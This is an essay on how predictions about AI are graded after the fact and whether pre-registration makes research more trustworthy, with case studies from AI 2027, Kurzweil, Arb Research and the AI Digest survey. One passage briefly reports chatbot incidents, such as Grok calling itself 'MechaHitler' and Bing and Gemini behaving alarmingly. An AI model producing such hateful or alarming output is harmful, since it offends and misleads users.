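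AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%. A grader could call this a miss, say that AI made 19% of the predicted gain, or say that the score was 88% of the predicted level. All three are correct, but the last is misleading because the starting score was already about 85% of the predicted level.

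Even the unit can change how a result sounds. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, put reality about one month behind the scenario. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace from April to December is equivalent to a lag of about three months, but the lag sounds milder.

### Adding and dropping claims

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Some of the rise since February presumably reflects faster progress, but they also changed what they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They left out a prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data. They also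 split their estimate of AI's effect on research speed into separate public and internal figures.

The benchmark predictions they dropped included one of the scenario's clearest misses, while the computing predictions had mostly been on pace, so it isn't obvious which way the changes moved the average. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but not for tracking someone's accuracy, because a miss should stay on the record after its date has passed. A registry of AI risk claims would probably want to do both, and it would need different rules for each.

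To their credit, the authors kept their worst prediction, which was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. A survey showed no progress on it, but they thought AI had clearly become more prominent and wondered if they should have chosen a better measure. A grader who replaced the survey for that reason would have had a plausible justification, and the scenario would have scored better.

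A grader can also change the score by choosing whether to count claims that have not come due. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) lists 51% of the 53 predictions it tracks as confirmed, ahead or on track, but nine of the 53 are not yet testable. Excluding those nine raises the figure to 61%. Also excluding the 13 marked "emerging", on the grounds that it is too early to tell, raises it to 87%.

### Giving credit for partial hits

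Half credit for partial hits raises the State of AI Report's overall score only modestly, because just 13 of its 69 graded forecasts were partial. It matters much more for the ten forecasts from 2025, of which two were hits and five were partial:

| Forecasts from | Hits only | Half credit for partial hits | Full credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (8 forecasts) | 38% | 44% | 50% |
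| 2024 (10 forecasts) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 (10 forecasts) | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years (69 forecasts) | 48% | 57% | 67% |

2025 was easily the worst year in the report's history if only hits count, but 2018 was slightly worse if half credit is included. With full credit, which the report does not use, 2025 was as good as 2024.

The report gives both strict and half-credit totals, so readers can choose between them, but they can't as easily judge whether a forecast deserved to be called partial. A forecast counts as partial if it got the general direction right but missed on a detail. For example, the event may have been larger or smaller than predicted, a different company may have led the trend, or a figure may have come close to a threshold without crossing it. The report does not specify how close the figure has to come. It includes a short justification for every verdict and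 advice to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". Setting a margin in advance, such as within 20% of the threshold, would remove some of the discretion in scoring.

### Deciding what the words meant

*AI 2027* also made many predictions in words, and the authors judged most of them on pace. Some of these grades were loose. The scenario described coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat apps such as Slack and Teams. The authors did not think people had used agents that way especially often, but judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct because agents had become more autonomous.

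This group also included the scenario's claims about danger. The scenario said that the leading company's new model in late 2025 "could offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". The authors graded this as on track because OpenAI had raised its biological risk level to "high" and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. A reader objected that both companies had acted partly as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The reader added that the studies behind these decisions were about helping novices, and that there was much less evidence that such help could enable a novice to pose a real risk. The scenario had not defined "substantial help", so the authors chose the companies' safety levels as the test only when they graded the claim.

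A condition written in advance can narrow a dispute over scoring without ending it. The scenario predicted that real use of AI would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Gemini behaved alarmingly. A footnote excluded incidents that users had encouraged. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it. The authors listed the incident as a potential counterexample and left open how far it should count.

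A single reading makes a large difference in Edison's (2026) scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. Edison graded eight of the essay's predictions and found three on track, one wrong, and four still open or too early to grade. The one graded wrong was that open-source AI would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. As evidence against it, Edison cited Chinese open models that were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones and much cheaper.

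Edison rejected a narrow reading of Aschenbrenner's claim, under which he meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary. Those models have stayed proprietary, but the essay's policy advice depends on the broader claim, because locking down American laboratories gains the United States less if open models are nearly as good. Edison had also set a general rule of reading a text as a careful reader in 2024 would have, which at least prevents an author from retreating to a safer meaning later.

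A commenter thought that the prediction was a miss but not a clear one, since investors were still paying enormous sums for a proprietary lead. Edison partly agreed, granting that "open source will fade" and "there will be a lasting lead" are different claims. Someone could believe that the first had failed and the second was undecided. Of the four predictions settled enough so far to be graded on track or wrong, three are on track on the broad reading and all four on the narrow one. Edison also left AI revenue off the list of Aschenbrenner's graded predictions, despite noting that it was well behind the essay's projection. Counting it as a miss would make the score on the broad reading three out of five.

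Forecasters sometimes grade their own predictions more harshly than the evidence warrants. *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) describes its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. During a run of AI proofs, the author decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but the result was more ambiguous on a closer look.

### Five gradings of Ray Kurzweil

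The longest dispute of this kind concerns Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who made many predictions for 2009 in his 1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 of them. He judged 115 correct and 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 86%, and found only three wrong. Other people's results were much lower:

| Grader | Material | Judged right |
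|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong | 10 predictions chosen at random | 50% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements from the book | 42% |
| Volunteers on the site Youtopia | Predictions from the same book | 30% |
| Luu | A separate list from Wikipedia | 7% |

The middle three results come from *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) and count statements that graders found true or weakly true. In 2022 the blogger Dan Luu got 7% after checking a Wikipedia list that an admirer of Kurzweil had cited as evidence of the 86%. Luu graded a different list, so stricter grading can explain only part of that gap.

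Kurzweil read his own predictions generously when he scored them. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct partly because people carried phones and iPods in their pockets. He also marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct, after counting music players and cameras as portable computers. He is right that the marketing categories of 2010 are a poor guide to what he meant in the 1990s, and his full prediction did describe devices that make phone calls and give directions, but it is hard to count a phone in a pocket as embedded in clothing.

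He also argued that predictions that would come true a year or two late were essentially correct, because he had made them by decade. He applied the same reasoning to his bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. If it happened in 2033, he would lose the bet, but he thought his vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

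The State of AI Report takes the opposite approach. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019 and has not changed the grade, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. Both approaches can be reasonable. An error of a few years may not matter to someone deciding whether to prepare for a danger at all, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to prepare this year. A grader who chooses between the approaches afterwards will almost always know which one gives the more favourable score.

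Some of the disagreement came from how people divided the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50% if the parts are counted separately. A grader who treated the sentence as one prediction would probably give him nothing, since the part about conventional roads was barely a prediction. Another commenter pointed out that Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of components on a chip) could be presented as one prediction or as dozens, about laptops, supercomputers and so on, and that nearly all of them would succeed or fail together.

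Outside graders can also be wrong. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested several reasons why they might have marked Kurzweil down. They may not have known about new products that proved him right, and readers of that forum were likely to be less charitable to him than he was to himself. Kurzweil complained that one critic had listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones, ignoring nearly all of the rest. Even so, no outside grading in the table comes close to 86%. But Armstrong's two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points, and slightly more than 10% of the predictions were impossible to decide. Readers of an archive with only one grader can't see this disagreement.

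### How Arb Research graded three science-fiction writers

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a careful attempt to grade predictions after their outcomes were known. It began with a sceptical question about AI forecasts, which was whether past thinkers had been any good at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to test this on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. To avoid picking forecasters who had already turned out well, he chose these three for their fame as the "Big Three" of science fiction rather than for their accuracy.

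Arb gathered 475 files covering about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and excluded all their fiction. Its researchers searched the files for predictions by software and by hand, then scored the hundreds they found with help from contractors. They rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to go on. Karnofsky ignored the few predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein got closer to 35%.

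The difficulty ratings matter because forecasters can raise their hit rate by making safe predictions. Some of Heinlein's hits were predictions that nobody would achieve things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. He also wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it. If both predictions were about the same period, someone who found only one would record a hit or a miss depending on which it was.

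But a prediction's difficulty is hard to judge once what it predicted seems ordinary, and graders disagree about it. Between Karnofsky's first draft and the final version, Arb lowered one prediction's difficulty rating to 3. That removed it from Karnofsky's strictest category, although he thought it more impressive than any prediction left at level 4. Hindsight can also make a grader too harsh. Gavin Leech, who runs Arb, often smirked at an old claim and then realised that it had come true under a different name.

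Karnofsky concluded that the writers' record looked "fine", but acknowledged that there was no clear benchmark for "fine" and that others might disagree. He had a stake in the answer because he had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a poor record for past futurists would have counted against that argument. He published examples of hits and misses and linked to the full data so that readers could judge for themselves.

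### The case for grading late

Claims like Asimov's can only be graded late, because nobody asked him in 1964 to register predictions about 2014 under agreed criteria. The same applies when a researcher warns in an interview about a kind of AI danger that no tournament has asked about. A registry that scored only answers to its own questions would miss the people who noticed a danger before anyone else, and their records may be the most worth knowing.

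People who grade a claim later can also use evidence that did not exist when the claim was made. *AI 2027* could not have included predictions on several of the benchmarks its authors now consider most important, because nobody had built them yet.

Publishing the reasons for each grade partly offsets the grader's freedom. The AI Futures Project put its numerical predictions and their resolutions in a public spreadsheet, and the State of AI Report offers its full dataset for download. Arb promised $5 for each cell of its data it changed in response to a reader's criticism. Outside checking can find mistakes that rules fixed in advance would not prevent. In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong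 and Sotala agreed.

Regrading works best for averages and partial credit, where a reader who dislikes the published total can recalculate it in a few minutes. It works less well for the choice of claims, because readers can't regrade predictions that are missing from the dataset, such as any in the two-thirds of the science-fiction writers' nonfiction that Arb did not search. Readers who regrade also know the outcomes, so a sceptic and an admirer of *AI 2027* could calculate different paces from the same spreadsheet and both give good reasons.

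## Has fixing plans in advance made research more trustworthy?

Scientists have much the same freedom as someone grading *AI 2027* in hindsight. Once they have seen their data, they can choose which outcome to report, which participants to leave out and which statistical test to run, and some of those choices will make the results look better. Pre-registration is meant to limit this freedom by having researchers publish a dated record of a study before they know its results. Some add a pre-analysis plan, which details which hypotheses they will test and how. Pre-registration is probably the best-measured case of fixing rules in advance.

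### Registration with and without a plan

The most useful evidence comes from economics. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. In 83 of the articles, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of those registrations included a pre-analysis plan. The main economics registry makes the plan optional, and nobody vets the plans researchers upload.

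A test statistic measures how large a result is compared with its uncertainty. By convention, a result is significant if the statistic is above 1.96, which would happen only 5% of the time if there were no real effect. A large collection of honest results should have about as many statistics just below 1.96 as just above it. If researchers adjust their analyses until the results become significant, which is called p-hacking, there will be too few just below and too many just above. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found such a jump among drug trials that had not been preregistered. Journals that prefer significant results can produce the same pattern, so the jump could come from p-hacking or publication bias. P-hacking that pushes results well past 1.96 would not produce a jump there.

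On this test, registration alone made no detectable difference. Brodeur and colleagues looked at the 3,870 statistics within 0.5 of the line. Those from pre-registered trials were about 2 percentage points less likely to be on the significant side, which could easily be chance. Plans did seem to matter. Among pre-registered trials, results near the line were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a plan. A second method, which estimates how strongly journals favour significant results, gave a similar picture:

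| Trials | How many times likelier a significant result was to reach publication |
|---|---|
| Not pre-registered (231 articles) | 1.67 |
| All pre-registered (83 articles) | 1.65 |
| Pre-registered without a plan (39 articles) | 2.09 |
| Pre-registered with a plan (44 articles) | 1.38 |

Trials registered without a plan look worst. Plans may restrain the researchers who write them, or researchers who register without a plan may differ from others. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with plans and unregistered trials in the share of results just above the significance threshold. The benefit of having a plan appeared only at the 5% threshold, not at the looser 10% threshold that economists sometimes use.

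These data are observational, so they can't show that plans caused the difference. Researchers who volunteer a plan may be more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the correlation might not survive if journals made plans compulsory, because researchers could comply with a vague one. They wrote a plan for their own study before cleaning the data, but it did not include the comparison of trials with and without plans, which is the main evidence that plans help. They added that comparison later, following suggestions from other researchers, and label it exploratory.

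Many registrations were too loose to restrict researchers much. Some gave the main outcome as something like "health outcomes" rather than, for example, the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the results in pre-registered articles concerned outcomes missing from the registration. However, Brodeur and colleagues found no clear evidence that trials with more specific registrations had less p-hacking, so it isn't certain that detail made plans useful.

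### Checking whether researchers followed their plans

Medicine has stricter rules than economics. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The journals had endorsed the CONSORT guidelines, which require researchers to report the outcomes they specified in advance and declare any changes. A trial's primary outcome is its main measure of whether the treatment worked. Replacing it, or changing any other planned outcome, is called outcome switching.

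The researchers correctly reported 76% of their prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. Openly declared changes counted as correct, because CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes if they say so and explain why. Researchers often have good reasons for such changes, so a stricter count would have mixed sensible changes with suspicious ones.

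Goldacre and colleagues found that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction letter, and they sent one for each. The journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs, while *The Lancet* printed 80% but took 150 days on average. Checking each trial took one to seven hours. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so the team relied on registry entries for the rest. Without this work, readers would not have known that researchers had departed from their plans. A registry of AI risk claims would similarly need someone to compare each grade with the published criteria, and a way to correct grades that don't match.

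Twenty of the research teams replied to the published letters, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies in a companion paper. One team said it had published its analysis plan before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. COMPare, however, judged trials against the plan that existed before the trial began. A plan written partway through a trial can still stop researchers from choosing outcomes by their results, as long as they haven't seen any results, but outsiders have to trust them about that. Another team pointed to a protocol it had sent privately to a journal, but that protocol named a different primary outcome from the one in the public registry. Researchers with two different plans can choose between them after seeing the results, which defeats the purpose of fixing a plan in advance.

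The problem seems to persist. In *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and estimated that about a third of trials have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. They stress that a discrepancy does not prove bias, but in a 2009 study they describe, 19 of the 23 discrepancies the researchers could assess favoured significant results.

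They also describe a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. Under one definition, the treatment reduced the odds of bleeding by 77%, which would be very strong evidence that it works. Under another, the reduction was only 6%, which would be no evidence at all. Researchers who had registered "bleeding" as their outcome could have reported either result without appearing to switch outcomes. Anyone who registers a forecast of a "serious AI incident" leaves a grader with a similar choice of definitions.

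Prieto and colleagues cite a more encouraging review of 600 trials. The reviewers found a usable record for only 123 of them, and judged that 89% of those had no risk of this bias in their primary outcomes. However, researchers who leave good records may well be the more careful ones.

Researchers in fields that adopted preregistration more recently also often depart from their plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Of the 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, 93 had registered no hypothesis or a different one. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 46% of the preregistered papers and 57% of those that were not preregistered. A bigger gap would be surprising, since most of the preregistered papers tested a hypothesis that had not been registered.

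### Do stricter commitments produce fewer positive results?

The strictest form of pre-registration is the Registered Report. Researchers send a journal their plan, and reviewers assess it before anyone collects data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that researchers can then make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, and that more than 300 journals have adopted the format. A Registered Report removes much of the motive for p-hacking as well as the opportunity, since the journal will publish even a disappointing result.

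*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel and colleagues, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary studies. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary studies and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible factor, but it might not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as when they repeat somebody else's experiment. A 96% success rate is suspicious even without the comparison. As Bennett and colleagues point out about their own field, studies often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so about a fifth would fail even if every hypothesis were true.

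Ordinary preregistration tends to be associated with smaller differences. In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research that links brain measurements to psychological traits, 81% of preregistered studies found at least one significant association, compared with 97% of the others. Only 26 of the 515 studies were preregistered, so the 81% figure is rough.

The largest change was in heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered before publication, and 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and two found a benefit.

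Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their main one. If researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, about half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the 57% rate before 2000. This makes it more plausible that registration was responsible for the drop. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether newer trials had a harder comparison to beat, but the share that used a placebo hardly changed.

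Even so, they say they can't show that registration was the cause. Routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become much more involved in designing trials. Some of the later trials also had funding years before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their researchers can't have registered them at the outset. If registration helped in those cases, it did so by fixing outcomes partway through.

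Commercial funding offers another way to test registration. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different sponsors. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Oostrom attributes most of this difference to companies leaving unfavourable trials unpublished, though the estimate depends on strong assumptions about trials that nobody outside the companies can see.

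Many leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. The sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations before the requirement to about 0.07 afterwards. It was close to zero among registered trials, although that comparison is statistically weaker. Oostrom can't fully separate registration from other changes, including a 2007 law that required companies to report results. It is also unclear how registration would have reduced the effect. Oostrom's sample contained results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If most results were still missing, companies could have continued to hide the bad ones.

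Overall, the evidence supports binding commitments more strongly than registration alone. The results are strongest where a journal enforced the plan or researchers had to name one main outcome, and weak where researchers could register a vague plan and then ignore it. But none of these studies randomly assigned researchers to pre-register, and the fields with the largest changes were also changing in other ways.

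### Does it matter when someone chose the test?

Philosophers disagree about whether a result is stronger evidence because somebody predicted it. In the early literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a prediction is a consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation is one that somebody had already verified. Predictivists hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. Choi argues in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that all kinds of predictivists have reason to support pre-registration, although their reasons differ.

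The case for choosing a test in advance is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a researcher measures 20 unrelated effects of a drug that does nothing. Each has a 5% chance of looking significant, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If she had named one effect beforehand, it would have had only a 5% chance of looking significant. A single significant effect is therefore much stronger evidence if she named it in advance.

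Critics of predictivism reply that the problem is the 20 attempts, and that the date matters only as a sign of how many there were. If a researcher reports all 20, readers can require each result to be significant at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. These critics conclude that a researcher who is fully open about her choices gives readers all the information they could have got from the date. The economist John Maynard Keynes took a strong version of this view in 1921, when he called the special virtue of prediction imaginary.

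*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) argues that a hypothesis can pass a severe test (roughly, one it would probably have failed if it were false) even if nobody specified the hypothesis beforehand. Its example is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers tested Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. One set of photographs came out blurred, and the astronomers used the same data to find an explanation for the blur and to test that explanation. The post also quotes research finding that preregistration makes it easier for other scientists to judge how severe a test was. So one can reject predictivism, the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly if the hypothesis predicted it in advance, and still want researchers to register their plans.

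The critics seem to be right about the logic, but openness works only for choices that someone can list. A researcher can report every test she ran, but even if she ran only one, neither she nor her readers can count the tests she would have run if the data had looked different. Graders of AI risk claims have the same problem. The AI Futures Project disclosed that it had used companies' safety levels to judge whether AI could give "substantial help" to terrorists. Readers can't tell what it would have used if those levels had stayed the same, and the graders may not know either.

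### How forecasts differ from studies

A study's author largely controls the data, because she decides whom to recruit, what to measure and when to stop. A forecaster who warns of a serious AI incident rarely has any control over whether one happens. An archived claim is also already a prediction in the philosophers' sense. Nobody needed a registered plan to establish that Brundage made his claim about 2025 before the year ended.

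People can still fit a claim's meaning to the outcome, and the grader usually decides that meaning. The research on pre-registration is therefore mostly relevant to graders, and it gives some support to making them commit to criteria before they know the outcome. It offers very little evidence on whether forecasters need to see those criteria before making a claim, because the same people normally write a study's hypothesis and its test, often in one document. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of fixing rules before claims from the effect of fixing them before outcomes.

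The findings about unpublished trials carry over more directly. A commentator who makes many predictions and later publicises only the successful ones acts much like a company that publishes only its successful trials. An archive could prevent this by recording all of a person's claims as the person makes them, even if it had no scoring rules yet.

Forecasters usually don't control the outcomes they predict, but AI companies are the main exception. A company that predicts when its models will reach a dangerous level of ability may also design the tests, set the threshold and decide when to publish the results. It is then much like a drug company running a trial of its own drug.

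## How do rules fixed in advance go wrong?

An AI company that rates how dangerous its own models are can also change the rating system. That is awkward for a registry that has already written the ratings into its rules, as AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, found with its forecasting survey for 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people, most of them worried about AI, forecast where various measures of AI progress and risk would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

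| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI rates a model "medium" on cybersecurity | 60% likely | Yes |
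| OpenAI rates a model "medium" on autonomy | 65% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model "high" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model "high" on persuasion | 40% likely | None |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

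### When the measure changes

The persuasion question has no outcome because OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. The blogger Zvi rejected OpenAI's argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, but the forecasts could not be graded either way.

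Two other questions, on cybersecurity and autonomy, avoided the same problem through lucky timing. Both depended on a model reaching "medium", and the new framework kept only the levels "high" and "critical". OpenAI had already rated two models "medium" before April. If its models had improved a little more slowly, the organisers would have had no official rating to check.

In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they would be unable to resolve the survey's fourth risk question, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because OpenAI had changed its categories. It now tracked biological and chemical abilities as one category and had moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. At that point no model had reached "high" in the new category. The organisers eventually resolved the question Yes, which seems reasonable,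 since the new category covers much of the old one. But a forecaster who had said 30% would get a poor Brier score of 0.49 from a Yes and no score if the question were void. The survey's rules didn't specify which outcome applied, so the organisers had to decide after the forecasts were in.

Voiding a question can change what an honest forecaster should report. Suppose she thinks a model has a 40% chance of reaching "high" on persuasion. She also thinks the company would drop the category in half of those cases, and never otherwise. The question then has an 80% chance of being scored and a 20% chance of resolving Yes. Voided cases don't count towards her score, so her best report is 20/80, or 25%. OpenAI gave a different reason for dropping persuasion, but a forecaster who suspects companies of avoiding bad ratings would have grounds to lower her number. Readers would mistake the lower number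 for optimism about the technology.

Benchmarks caused smaller problems. The RE-Bench question was about the average score on seven named tasks, where 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution. The result of 1.13 covers only five of them. The average for all seven would have been about 0.8 if the model had made no progress on the other two, and about 1.5 if it had reached the highest estimated maximum scores on both. So the forecast of 1.1 might have been almost exactly right or far off.

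The Cybench result also has a harmless gap. The organisers had fixed the question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 version. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who graded her own survey answers on Planned Obsolescence, notes there that Anthropic had reproduced only 39 of the tasks and that its model solved 32. The score on all 40 would be 80% if the model failed the missing task and 82.5% if it solved it.

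Epoch AI first published an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction moved the best AI from below the computer science students' score of 72.4% to just above it. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the benchmark's maintainers had changed most of the tasks in July, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data. The 24.5% that forecasters saw as the starting point came from a largely different test.

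On FrontierMath, the starting figure of about 24% was OpenAI's own result for its o3 model, but the final figure came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. Forecasters who added their expected progress to OpenAI's figure therefore started too high for the test that would decide their score.

The revenue question gave forecasters an outdated baseline. AI Digest told them that the three companies' combined revenue was running at $4.7 billion a year, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure they were given. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline could explain roughly 40% of the error. This assumes that forecasters multiplied the number they were given, as Cotra thinks she did. Revenue grew to about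 4.8 times the correct figure, so most forecasts would have been too low even with the correct figure.

Then xAI bought the social network X, most of whose revenue is unrelated to AI. Binksmith and colleagues said they would estimate the AI-related part. Writing a rule about this merger in 2024 would have been strange, and no list of contingencies will cover everything.

None of these problems overturns Epoch AI's overall finding that the typical forecaster did well on benchmarks, badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, although RE-Bench is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranking of individual forecasters is less secure. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%, so people who answered later had better information. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st of 413 overall but eighth of the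 138 who forecast before the announcement. Either ranking is legitimate, and a registry that names its best forecasters should decide beforehand how to treat late entries.

Registries can also fix rules for when a measure changes. They can name the version of a benchmark, as AI Digest did for Cybench, and say what replaces a source that disappears. They can set a date after which corrections no longer affect scores, and name someone to settle anything the rules don't cover. This leaves some discretion, but much less than a grader has without rules. The organisers' update in May was similarly useful because it explained how they intended to settle the awkward questions, so outsiders could see when they later did something else.

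### When a claim is altered to make it scoreable

Rules can also go wrong at the start, if the organisers replace a question that matters with one they can grade. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality, though readers would naturally want to know how likely the experts thought each one was.

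This is a panel-judged question, meaning that a named group of people will settle it by what they say at a later date. Its advantage is that the institute can count the votes in 2030. But although the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror that scenario.

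titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum who took up the problem after another reader spotted it, showed how different these two things are. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. (This ignores the moderate scenario to keep the sums simple.) The average share she expects is

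0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

That is her best answer because the institute scores squared error. If it scored absolute error, her best answer would be her median, which is 20% because she thinks there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%. Neither answer equals the 23% chance she gives rapid progress.

The same sums can be run backwards from the published figure. If an expert with these views of the panel answered 23%, her own probability of rapid progress would be r in

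0.2 + 0.7r = 0.23,

which is about 4%. If she expected the panel to be wrong only 10% of the time in either case, it would be about 16%. It would be 23% only if she expected the whole panel to get it right. One number from each expert isn't enough to tell these apart. As titotal points out, an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is a coin toss and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

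Experts probably didn't do these sums, and many may not have noticed that they needed to. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what the panellists were supposed to estimate. One respondent, a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments), said afterwards that he had misread it. The 23% may therefore mix answers to different questions, which makes it hard to use as a forecast of AI progress or as a test of how well experts predict the panel.

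The choice of scenarios adds another difficulty, because even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less than that still had to choose "slow" as the closest match. A vote for a scenario therefore doesn't necessarily mean the voter believed it would happen. The reader who first noticed the problem had raised this too, and the institute quickly agreed to revise the report's wording.

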